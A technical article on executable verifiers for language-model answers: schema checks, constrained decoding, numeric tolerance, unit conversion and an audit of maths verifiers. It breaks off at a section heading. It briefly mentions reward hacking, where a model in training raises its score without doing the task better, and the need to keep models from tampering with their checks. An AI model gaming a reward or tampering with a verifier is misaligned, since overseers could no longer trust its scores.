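# Executable verifiers for language-model answers: schema, numeric-tolerance and counterfactual checks

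## What an executable verifier is

An executable verifier is a program that decides, by a fixed rule, whether to accept an answer from a language model. It takes the question, the model's answer and, if there is one, a reference answer, which is the value or label the model's answer should match. It returns accept, reject or no verdict. Researchers write these programs so that a person or a second language model, called a model judge, doesn't have to assess every answer. The literature often uses "verifier" for both programs and model judges. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists model judges as one family of verifiers, alongside programs that compare final answers and programs that run the response.

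The practice has roots in code and in mathematics. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) counted generated code as correct if it passed unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. They took this measure from earlier work on code translation and argued that human developers judge code the same way. In mathematics, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) used a dataset whose solutions put the final answer in a typeset box, so a program can read the answer and compare it with the key.

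### From text to verdict

Written as a function, a verifier is

V(question, answer, reference) → accept, reject or no verdict

and the reference drops out where the rule needs none. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, define it as a Python function of the task input, the model's output and any values extracted from that output, with 0 and 1 as the only results.

Suppose the answer in the key is 1000 and the model writes three lines of working that end in "so the total is $1,000". The program first finds the answer in the text (extraction), which is easy if the answer is in a box or follows a set phrase. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) used a prompt in which every worked example ended with "The final answer is" followed by the answer. Next, the program removes formatting differences that don't affect the meaning, here the currency sign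 and the comma (normalisation). It then compares the result with the key. The strictest comparison is character by character. A looser one reads both sides as numbers, and a still looser one uses an algebra library such as SymPy, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. Finally, the program turns the result of the comparison into a verdict.

A benchmark score depends partly on the checker. When *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems* added the SymPy comparison, measured accuracy on the MATH problems rose by around 1%, with no change to the model. Xin (2026) concludes more generally in *Where the Verifier Fails* that extraction, normalisation and comparison are all design decisions, and that each fails in its own way.

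The third outcome, no verdict, should be recorded separately. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of verifiers written by language models, lists four causes: a missing verifier, a time-out, a crash and malformed output. Xin argues against counting these as rejections, because a verifier that crashed on every wrong answer of some type would then appear to catch them all. Reports should instead give the verifier's coverage, the share of cases on which it returns a verdict, alongside its accuracy on those cases. Coverage can still miss some failures. Yin and colleagues note that a verifier may catch its own internal error and return a reject, which looks like an ordinary verdict although the intended check may never have finished.

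### Grounding

Grounding means tying an answer to something outside its text that can contradict it, such as an answer key, the result of running a program, or the state of a database after an AI agent has finished changing it. If the key lists 30, an answer of 24 does not match it, however fluent the explanation.

Grounding and fixed rules are different properties, though they usually go together. A rule that only counts words, or only checks that an answer contains the right fields, is mechanical but doesn't check the answer against the facts. Conversely, a model judge can have some grounding if it sees the reference answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives its judge the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and asks for "YES" or "NO".

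The external check also has to test the right thing. Gupta and Joshi give the example of Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks mathematical proofs. That program can certify that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, name three concerns in managing executable checks: the check has to run dependably (execution reliability), it has to test what the task requires (specification adequacy), and the model must not be able to tamper with it (verifier integrity). Lean's limitation is one of specification adequacy, so better engineering of the checker would not fix it.

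### Fixed rules and model judges

The most obvious advantage of a fixed rule is that it gives the same verdict on the same input. Model judges don't always do this, even with the usual precautions. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) held each judge to one model version, set its temperature to zero to remove deliberate randomness from its choice of words, and ran it ten times on identical comparisons. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, the main judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a flip rate of 4.9% per item, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at all. Rates varied widely between judges, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was only 0.13%. The main judge's noise mostly averaged out, and the set of top-ranked models was the same in every run. Instability of this size therefore matters little for a leaderboard, but more when a decision depends on a single verdict.

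A program may not give the same verdict every time it checks the same answer. Xin had to pin the version of a parsing component because its behaviour differs between versions, and gave each comparison a five-second limit, so a slow machine could time out and return no verdict. For this reason, Yin and colleagues included a repeatability test in their audit, which requires the verifier to make the same decision when it is rerun on the same case from the same starting state.

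Fixed rules also take little compute. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts on five machines with ordinary processors and no model calls. Anyone who doubts a rejection can read the line of code that produced it. A judge may give a reason with its verdict, but that reason may not be what produced the verdict.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe programmatic checks as often highly accurate where they apply, but narrow and laborious to design for each task. They describe model judges as flexible but inconsistent and too easily swayed by answers that sound plausible. Yin and colleagues point out that someone solving a task needs only one valid solution, whereas a verifier must accept all of them. This requirement makes programmatic checks narrow. It is easy to meet for a sum but hard for a software repair, because many different code changes can fix the same fault, and nobody has a useful rule for checking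 a persuasive essay.

### Three uses and two kinds of error

The oldest use of a verifier is scoring a benchmark. It checks a few hundred or a few thousand answers, and the share it accepts is the model's accuracy. A second use is deciding whether to release an individual answer to the person who asked. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this decision for simulators written by language models, using 9,792 program-question pairs. One of its rules accepts a simulator's answer only if the simulator exactly reproduces the recorded run that the question concerns. A third use is training, where the verdict becomes a reward. The same checkers often have more than one use. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* computes both its training rewards and its test scores with exact matching, a mathematical comparison program, code execution and a model judge, each on different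 datasets.

These uses call for different handling of a missing verdict. Yin and colleagues give such cases no credit but keep them in the denominator. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* treats a judge's unreadable reply as a decision to withhold the answer, which is the cautious choice when the answer would go to a user. A training loop requires a numerical score for every answer, so its designer has to decide in advance what score a crash receives.

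A verifier can go wrong by passing a wrong answer, a false accept, or by failing a correct one, a false reject. Many papers write "false positive" and "false negative" for the same things. The two rates have different denominators:

false-accept rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

false-reject rate = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

Suppose a checker rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right then loses 8 correct answers, gains 2 wrong ones and scores 74. A model that gets 20 right loses 2, gains 8 and scores 26. The gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to 48. Both error rates presuppose a standard of correctness. If that standard covers the reasoning as well as the final answer, accepting a right number from a faulty argument is a false accept, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

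Training of the third kind goes by the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate neural network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and uses its scores as the reward. *Tulu 3* keeps the training objective and puts a verification function in the reward model's place. For each question the model produces several answers, the verifier gives each a 1 or a 0, and the training procedure makes the rewarded answers more likely. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation, answer *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the weight

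*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With four answers of which the verifier accepts one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and the other three about −0.58 each. If the verifier falsely rejects that one correct answer, all four rewards are 0, every weight is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

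*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which popularized the approach, gave equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified place, such as a box, and for programming problems its code had to pass prepared test cases. Its developers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which a model in training finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better.

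### A queue at a service desk

Customers arrive at a desk at random, 8 an hour on average. A single clerk serves them in order of arrival and can serve 10 an hour on average, with service times that also vary at random. How long is it, on average, from a customer's arrival to their departure?

In the standard model, customers arrive independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and service times follow an exponential distribution. University of Bristol's *Simple queueing models* (2012) derives a mean time in the system of 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the arrival rate and μ the service rate. Here that is 1/(10 − 8) of an hour, or 30 minutes. A rough count gives the same result. The clerk is busy 80% of the time, which in this model means that a new customer finds 4 people present on average. Serving those 4 and the newcomer at an average of 6 minutes each takes 30 minutes. (The person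 already at the desk counts in full because, with exponential service times, the expected time remaining doesn't depend on how long service has already taken.) MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* stresses that time in the system includes both waiting and service. Waiting alone takes 24 of the 30 minutes, so 24 minutes would be the correct answer to a question about waiting time only.

If the clerk serves 12 an hour instead of 10, the mean time falls from 30 minutes to 1/(12 − 8) of an hour, or 15 minutes. The time halves even though the clerk is only one fifth faster, because the margin between service and arrivals doubles from 2 an hour to 4. Scaling 30 minutes by 10/12 gives 25 minutes, which understates the decrease.

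If the clerk still serves 10 people an hour but instead always calls the latest arrival first, without interrupting a service under way, individual waits become much more uneven, but the mean time in the system stays at 30 minutes. The calling order does not change how fast the clerk works through the line, so there are still 4 people present on average. Little's law, which holds for any service order, equates the mean number present with the arrival rate times the mean time in the system, so the mean time is 4 divided by 8, or half an hour. Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison state more generally that any rule that never interrupts a job and ignores its size gives the same mean as serving in order of arrival.

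Three checks can test an answer to such a question. A schema check tests whether the answer contains a number, a unit from an allowed list, and a direction ("rises", "falls" or "stays the same"). A numeric check converts the number to minutes and tests whether it is close enough to the reference value. A direction check ignores the size of the change and compares only the claimed direction with the true one, which is "falls" for the faster clerk and "stays the same" for the new order of service. For the faster clerk, the checks give the following results on four possible answers.

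| Answer | Schema check | Numeric check | Direction check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, minutes, falls | accept | accept | accept |
| 25, minutes, falls | accept | reject | accept |
| 15, minutes, rises | accept | accept | reject |
| "Customers will get away a good deal sooner." | reject | no verdict | no verdict |

The sentence in the last row is true, but it fails the schema check because it lacks the program-readable fields that the schema requires. Without those fields, the numeric-tolerance and counterfactual checks have nothing to compare.

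## Schema checks

A schema check tests whether an answer has the form that later checks need. Most schema checks work on JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format that writes an object as a list of named fields between braces. JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON texts to accept. For questions about the service desk, a schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
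  "properties": {
    "value": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "unit": {"enum": ["seconds", "minutes", "hours"]},
    "direction": {"enum": ["rises", "falls", "stays the same"]}
  },
  "required": ["value", "unit", "direction"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `enum` introduces a list of allowed values, and the last line forbids fields that the schema doesn't name. A JSON parser reads the answer, and a program called a validator then compares it with the schema. For the faster clerk, they give these verdicts:

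| Answer | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `{"value": 15, "unit": "minutes", "direction": "falls"}` | accept | |
| `{"value": 15, "unit": "minutes", "direction": "falls",}` | reject | JSON doesn't allow a comma before the closing brace |
| `{"value": "15 minutes", "direction": "falls"}` | reject | the value is text, and there is no unit |
| `{"value": 15, "unit": "min", "direction": "falls"}` | reject | "min" is not on the list of units |

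### What a schema can express

A verifier has to parse an answer before checking it against the schema, so an answer with a stray comma fails before the schema check. An answer that parses must then have the right fields, each with the right type and a value in the allowed range. JSON Schema can specify the fields and types, and it can restrict values with lists of allowed values, numerical limits, length limits and patterns that text must match.

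At the fourth level, the fields must agree with one another. Suppose the schema also asked for the old mean time, in a field called `before`. An answer with 30 in `before`, 15 in `value` and "rises" in `direction` contradicts itself, but JSON Schema has no keyword for comparing two numbers in the same answer. Two lines of Python can do it:

```python
expected = "falls" if value < before else "rises" if value > before else "stays the same"
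consistent = direction == expected
```

JSON Schema has if-then rules that can check values against fixed ones, such as "if the unit is hours, the value is at most 24". Comparing an answer's values with each other usually requires code. Verma (2026) wrote extra checks of this kind for *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, including one that compared the stated number of entities with the number listed. *Prove What You Can* (2026), which has models write logical derivations as JSON, needed code to confirm that each step cites only earlier steps.

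The result also depends on the validator's settings. By default, Pydantic, a widely used Python validation library, converts the text "15" to the number 15 and ignores extra fields, while the schema above rejects both. A wrong answer can still pass all four levels. For example, 25 minutes, down from 30, is well formed and consistent.

### Validating and retrying

The simplest way to get valid answers is to put the schema in the prompt, validate the reply and, if it fails, ask again with the error message attached. Verma ran this loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models on general-knowledge and financial questions. Each question went through three steps, each with a schema, and a failed step got up to three retries. Of 2,896 first attempts, 75.7% were valid. After retries, 948 of 973 runs completed all three steps.

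These averages depend heavily on one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and none of its 475 first attempts passed, because it wrapped every one in a code fence (the backticks that mark a code block). When Verma stripped the fences from all the fenced answers in the study, only 48.0% were valid. Most of the others had a field that was too long, but the error message sent back to the model had included only a parsing failure. All 24 Haiku runs that exhausted their retries ended on a length violation that had been present from the start, hidden by the fence. Verma suggests stripping the fence before composing the error message, so that the message identifies the real violation, but did not test whether this helps.

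Sometimes a schema rejects acceptable answers because its limits are too tight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly by exceeding length limits, by an average of 9% in one field and 15% in another. When Verma revalidated the same stored answers against a schema with higher limits, all 18 that had failed this way passed. Those were false rejects unless a later program needs the tighter limits.

Retrying also costs money, takes time and may never succeed, as JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* points out. Haiku needed an average of 9.36 attempts per completed run, when three would have been enough without failures. Other systems rarely need to retry. *Prove What You Can*, which also used the providers' own JSON modes where it could, had to retry only 34 of 4,085 responses.

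### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents invalid output while the model is writing. A language model produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, describe what happens next. A checker finds the tokens that cannot lead to any valid complete text and sets their probabilities to zero. It then scales up the others so that they again sum to one:

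*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) · *m*(*v*) ÷ Σ*ᵤ* *p*(*u*) · *m*(*u*)

Here *p*(*v*) is the model's own probability for token *v*, *m*(*v*) is 1 if the checker allows the token and 0 if it blocks it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The program picks the next token using the new probabilities and repeats the process.

Suppose the model has written `{"value": 15, "unit": "` and its likely next tokens are `minutes` (0.5), `min` (0.2), `days` (0.2) and `hours` (0.1). No allowed unit starts with "days", so the checker blocks that token. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, and dividing each by 0.8 gives 0.625 for `minutes`, 0.25 for `min` and 0.125 for `hours`. The checker keeps `min` because "utes" can still follow. If the program picks `min`, the checker blocks the closing quotation mark at the next step, and the unit can only become "minutes". The last answer in the table above therefore can't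 occur.

Building a fast and correct checker is harder than this example suggests. A token can contain half a word or several brackets at once, so tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. The checker also has to judge tens of thousands of tokens within milliseconds at every step, so developers have to do much of the work in advance. Bhat and colleagues proved in Lean that a checker called GreatGramma allows exactly the right tokens, under stated assumptions about the grammar and vocabulary. While doing so, they found a bug in its published design that could let the text end in the middle of an element.

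Even a correct checker doesn't guarantee that the model finishes its output. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) describes decoders that keep opening nested objects, each legal, and never close them all. Raising the output limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of valid results. The paper's remedy is to steer the model toward tokens that bring the text closer to completion.

### How many schemas the tools support

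A decoding tool also has to translate the schema into rules for blocking tokens, and JSON Schema has many features. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collects 9,558 real schemas from sources such as GitHub and function-calling datasets, and tests six tools on most of them. The paper defines a tool's declared coverage as the share of schemas it processes without an error. Empirical coverage is the share for which its output is also valid, and compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage. All three are calculated over schemas, unlike a verifier's coverage, which is calculated over answers.

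The table gives their results for the easiest and one of the hardest collections, in percent.

| Tool | Function calls: declared | Function calls: empirical | Hard GitHub schemas: declared | Hard GitHub schemas: empirical | Hard GitHub schemas: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (schema in prompt only) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 | 69 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 | 63 |
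| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 | 6 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 | 100 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | – | – |

On simple function calls, the tools improved little on prompting the model alone. On the hard schemas, the best tool tripled the share of valid outputs but still failed on more than half. OpenAI rejected most of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all those it accepted. Outlines often ran out of time. The four open-source tools ran with the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Geng and colleagues generated only one output per schema, and one valid output doesn't prove that a tool would block every invalid one.

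One test of whether tools block the right texts used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has examples of valid and invalid JSON in 45 categories. A tool is over-constrained if it blocks valid texts and under-constrained if it lets invalid ones through. XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 categories and Guidance in one, though Guidance failed to compile some schemas in 25 categories.

The tools have changed since then, but the problem remains. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete JSON text that broke the original schema. An ordinary validator is therefore worth running on the output even after constrained decoding. It adds very little overhead and catches both errors caused by unsupported schema features and answers that were cut off.

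On the function-call schemas, Guidance cut the median time per token from 15.4 to 6.4 milliseconds by filling in text that the schema had already determined. Outlines and llama.cpp roughly doubled the original 15.4 milliseconds.

### Valid answers with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) measured how often well-formed answers are also right in *The Structured Output Benchmark*. They gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a human-written answer. The texts were Wikipedia passages, documents converted from images, and meeting transcripts. Across all three, every model returned valid JSON that fit the schema more than 84% of the time. None exceeded 80.4% value accuracy, the share of values that exactly match the human-written answer.

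The most accurate model, GLM-4.7, passed the JSON check 96.5% of the time, but only 80.4% of its values earned credit. Part of the gap arises because replies that failed the check got no credit for their values. Dividing 80.4 by 96.5 suggests that about one value in six earned no credit even in valid replies. Some of these may be false rejects, because the matching is strict. "United States" gets no credit if the expected answer is "American", and a correct list item gets none if it is in the wrong position. Others are plain errors. In one meeting, the target market for a product was people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which no schema could catch.

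The best value accuracy varied widely by source type, from 83.0% on Wikipedia passages to 67.2% on converted documents and 23.7% on meetings. Singh and colleagues work for a company whose own extraction model is among the 21, but that model did not come first on any of the three source types.

They also tested whether enforcing the schema helps, using three models and the 115 meeting questions. Value accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The JSON pass rate rose by almost 10 points for the two Gemini models and fell by 6 for GPT-5.4. This is a small test on the hardest material, but *STAGE* (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B, where constrained decoding improved the structure but not the values. Training the model for the task raised value accuracy by 22 points.

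Constrained decoding can still correct the format of a value that the model got right. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Between 78.6% and 100% of each model's outputs were valid without constraints, and all were valid with Outlines or XGrammar. Content accuracy also rose, from 77% to 99% for Llama 3.2 1B with XGrammar. On a receipt task, two models scored zero when they wrote prices as quoted text ("4.98") and full marks when the decoder forced them to write numbers.

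Another task required a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, with or without constraints, and the output passed because the schema required only at least one action. With only 14 tasks, each task shifts a model's validity rate by 7 points, so the percentages are rough, but the division between errors of form and errors of content is clearer.

### Do format rules harm reasoning?

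Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, argued that format rules make models reason worse, and that stricter rules do more harm. They tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B on school mathematics and small puzzles, with answers in free text or in formats such as JSON. On a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of several names, the providers' JSON mode did much worse than a plain instruction to write JSON. The paper attributes this to field order. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reason field, so it committed to an answer before writing any reasoning. On classification tasks, where the format narrows the choice to a few labels, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes better.

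In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that makes structured-output software. Kurt mainly objected that the free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts, and that one JSON prompt mentioned neither JSON nor the required fields. With a proper prompt and the reasoning field first, Llama 3 8B scored 77% on the letter puzzle with the structure enforced and 73% with the same prompt but no enforcement. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B and also found small gains from enforcement, such as a rise from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics. These replies undermine the 2024 claim as a general rule, but each rests on one small model and three simple tasks.

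Later work on harder tasks did find losses. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. All six open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) lost accuracy on average when they had to use a format. To find the cause, Lee and colleagues kept the prompt the same and switched constrained decoding on and off. Asking for the format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing from the request alone.

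*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three models, one of which, Qwen3-8B, Lee and colleagues had also tested. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, whereas enforcement lowered it by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Geng and colleagues had measured gains from enforcement on a Llama 3.1 8B model, so the effect can't depend on the model alone. Until someone explains the difference, developers have to compare accuracy with and without enforcement on their own model, prompt and schema.

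Schema size is part of the explanation. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave models hard mathematics problems and a long schema with fields for known values, approach, steps and verification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as accurate as in free text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues found no loss for Haiku, but in Fan's test nearly half of Haiku's JSON answers hit the output limit of 2,048 tokens, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought accuracy back to 84.0%. Haiku lost no accuracy with a short schema containing only one reasoning field and an answer. GPT-4o-mini also did badly with the long schema, and a higher limit did not help it, so truncation isn't the only cause.

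Leaving out the reasoning field can reduce accuracy far more than adding too many fields. With a schema for the answer alone, GPT-4o solved 17% of Fan's problems. With a reasoning field it solved 59%, slightly more than in free text. The same omission lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 5 points and Haiku's by almost nothing.

The usual remedy is to let the model reason before it has to follow the format. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then rewrite the answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it requires a second call to the model. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, use a single pass and apply the constraints only after the model produces a trigger token.

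A third option is to put a free-text reasoning field at the start of the schema. *Prove What You Can* does this and finds accuracy about equal to or slightly higher than with free-form reasoning. The service-desk schema could put a `reasoning` field before `value`. The prompt or the decoder has to enforce that order, because JSON treats an object's fields as unordered and a validator won't check it.

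### Required fields and invented values

A required field needs a value even when the question doesn't give enough information to work one out. Suppose a question gives the arrival rate at the desk but not the clerk's speed, so the mean time could be almost anything. Under the schema above, a model that writes "unknown" in the value field fails validation. Constrained decoding allows only a number there, so the model has to make one up, and the validator accepts it.

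*Structured outputs create false confidence*, a blog post by the software vendor BoundaryML, describes a receipt-extraction program that is given a picture of an elephant. The model should be able to reply that there is no receipt. Required text fields can also be filled with meaningless text. In Chavan's email task, Llama 3.2 1B filled the required message body with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." and got full marks, because the scoring only checked that the field was present. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano, when forced to write XML, often gave placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of answers, and its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points.

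The schema can offer a second form of answer for such cases:

```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {"$ref": "#/$defs/answer"},
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {"const": "cannot determine"},
        "missing": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["status", "missing"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

`answer` stands for the earlier schema, which the complete file would include under `$defs`. For the question without the clerk's speed, the model can now write "cannot determine" and name the service rate as missing. Allowing an empty `value` in the original schema would be simpler, but the schema would then also accept an answer that claims the time falls without giving a number. Using two separate forms rules out that combination without extra code.

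The "cannot determine" option gives the model a valid way to decline, but the model still has to recognise when to use it. A test of this needs both questions with missing information, where "cannot determine" is the reference answer, and ordinary questions, where it counts as wrong. A model that always declines would get a perfect score if every question had missing information, while a test with only ordinary questions would not penalise a model for always guessing instead of declining.

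## Numeric checks: reading a number, converting units and setting a tolerance

A numeric check has to find the number in an answer, read its unit and convert the number to the reference value's unit before comparing the two. Misreading a correct answer usually causes a false reject. A tolerance that is too narrow causes more false rejects, and one that is too wide lets wrong answers through.

### Finding the number

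If the answer follows a schema like the one for the service desk, the program reads the `value` and `unit` fields. Many benchmarks let the model answer in free text instead, and their graders search the text in a fixed order. The grader in *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026), a benchmark of calculations from radiotherapy and medical imaging, takes the last boxed expression. If there is no box, it looks for a line beginning "answer" or "final answer", then the last equation, then the last number. If the box contains a chain such as 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5, the grader takes the value after the last equals sign. It fails any response that gives a range or several alternatives, so a model can't improve its chances by listing two values.

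Such rules need testing on real outputs. Earlier versions of this grader marked correct answers wrong because the thousands separator was typeset in an unusual way, or because the unit had extra words after it, as in "2.956 mm Al" for a thickness of aluminium. Nusrat traced the failures of the three strongest pilot models by hand and found that four were faults of the benchmark, three of which came from how the grader parsed the answer.

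*THERMOQA* (Düzkar, 2026), a set of 293 engineering thermodynamics questions, extracts numeric answers in two ways. Text patterns look for phrases such as "h = 2943.12 kJ/kg" and keep the last match, because final answers usually come after the working. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, then reads the whole response and extracts the values again. The answer gets credit if either reading matches the reference, which raised scores by 1–3% over text patterns alone. However, because the program uses the answer key to choose between the two readings, an extraction error can raise a score but never lower it. If a response mentions the right value in its working and then settles on a wrong one, a single misreading is enough for the program to accept the wrong answer. Choosing the reading before looking at the key would avoid this.

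Models lost most of their marks on these questions for missing values, and much less often for values outside the tolerance. A grader that overlooks a value produces the same pattern as a model that leaves it out, so someone has to read the responses to tell which happened.

Another option is to have the model write a program. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) ask for a Python function that returns each number with its unit. They run the function and grade its output, so they don't have to find the number in prose. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in total. It can't try again after returning a wrong number that the grader can read, so retries fix only the format.

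### Converting units

Most unit conversions are multiplications. A grader that doesn't convert half an hour to 30 minutes compares 0.5 with 30. Nusrat uses Pint, a Python library for units, and tested the grader on reference answers rewritten in other units. The grader accepted all 7,334 answers in an equivalent unit and rejected all 8,234 in an incompatible one. Deciding which units are compatible depends partly on subject knowledge. The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but the gray measures absorbed energy and the sievert weights that energy by the harm it does, so the grader treats them as different quantities.

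When a scale has an offset or is logarithmic, the choice of unit changes the size of a relative error, so the designer of a check has to choose the scale as well as the tolerance. An answer of 25 °C for 20 °C is 25% off in degrees Celsius and 1.7% off in kelvin. *WirelessBench* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage wireless networks, compares power values in dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), a logarithmic unit. An answer of 31 dBm for 30 dBm is 3.3% off in dBm and 26% off in milliwatts.

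Graders also differ in how they treat a wrong unit. Tong and colleagues give no credit for "30 dBm" when the reference answer is "30 dB", because 30 dBm is a power of one watt and 30 dB is a ratio of 1,000. They also give no credit if an answer's power of ten differs from the reference's. Taken literally, this second rule would reject 9.99 when the reference is 10.0, because their exponents are 0 and 1. Testing whether the ratio of the two numbers exceeds ten would avoid this.

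Düzkar's grader is more lenient and infers the unit from the size of the number. It treats an enthalpy above 10,000 as joules per kilogram and divides it by 1,000, and it treats an efficiency above 1 as a percentage. This accepts correct answers in an unexpected unit, but it would also accept "2,943,120 kJ/kg", an answer that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Comparing expressions

To compare fractions, roots or formulas, the SymPy library subtracts one expression from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero, which works for √8 and 2√2. If the result isn't zero, the expressions may still be equal, because SymPy may not have found the right simplification. Algebra is also slower than comparing text, so programs often try the faster tests first. One of the verifiers that Xin tested compares the text, then the numerical values with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and only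 then uses SymPy.

An answer can equal the correct number and still be wrong because of its form. For example, 12/36 equals 1/3 but is wrong if the question asks for lowest terms. The verifier's author has to decide which forms to accept and should write the decision down.

### An audit of four verifiers

Xin measured how often verifiers reject a correct answer because of its form. The method takes an answer from the key and rewrites it by a rule that can't change its value, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. The verifier then compares the rewritten answer with the original. Because the two are equal, every rejection is a false reject, and nobody has to judge the case. Other rules change the value, for example by adding 1, and these expose false accepts.

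The audit used 43 rules and 4,990 answers, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Two were configurations of Math-Verify, a library from the AI company Hugging Face. The default configuration reads LaTeX, the usual notation for typesetting mathematics, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third verifier cleans up the text and compares it, using code derived from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was the three-step program that ends with SymPy. Xin scored each verifier only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

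| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted, where it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text clean-up | 95.2% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Three-step program | 87.3% | 87.3% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 100% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% | 53.8% |

The three-step program accepted every equivalent answer it could read, but it failed to read 3,967, including all 2,062 fractions that were not in lowest terms. Counting these crashes as rejections would make the program seem worse at comparing answers than the text clean-up, with 12.7% of correct answers rejected against 4.8%. To accept more correct answers, the program needs a better parser and the text clean-up needs a better way of comparing answers.

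Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of failures in the default Math-Verify configuration and 74.1% in the other. Both configurations accepted the fraction one half written in LaTeX but rejected it when a full stop followed. Removing a trailing full stop is easy, although people had blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

However, the 93.0% depends heavily on the mix of tests. About half of the equivalent answers given to that configuration differed from the original only in whitespace or punctuation, and it rejected 37.2% of these. It also rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets and intervals, of which there were only 634. Real model outputs would contain these forms in different proportions, and Xin did not measure the effect on any model's benchmark score.

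The spread between verifiers also depends on the sample. Xin wrote 2,000 of the 4,990 answers to fill gaps in the datasets, and without them acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3% and the three-step program moves slightly ahead of the text clean-up. On the same 31,266 pairs, the two Math-Verify configurations disagreed 49.9% of the time, though this count includes forms that the plain-expression version isn't meant to read. Acceptance of numbers in scientific notation ranged from 0% to 100%. Accuracy figures from two papers on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable unless both papers name the verifier, its version and its settings.

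### Absolute, relative and combined tolerance

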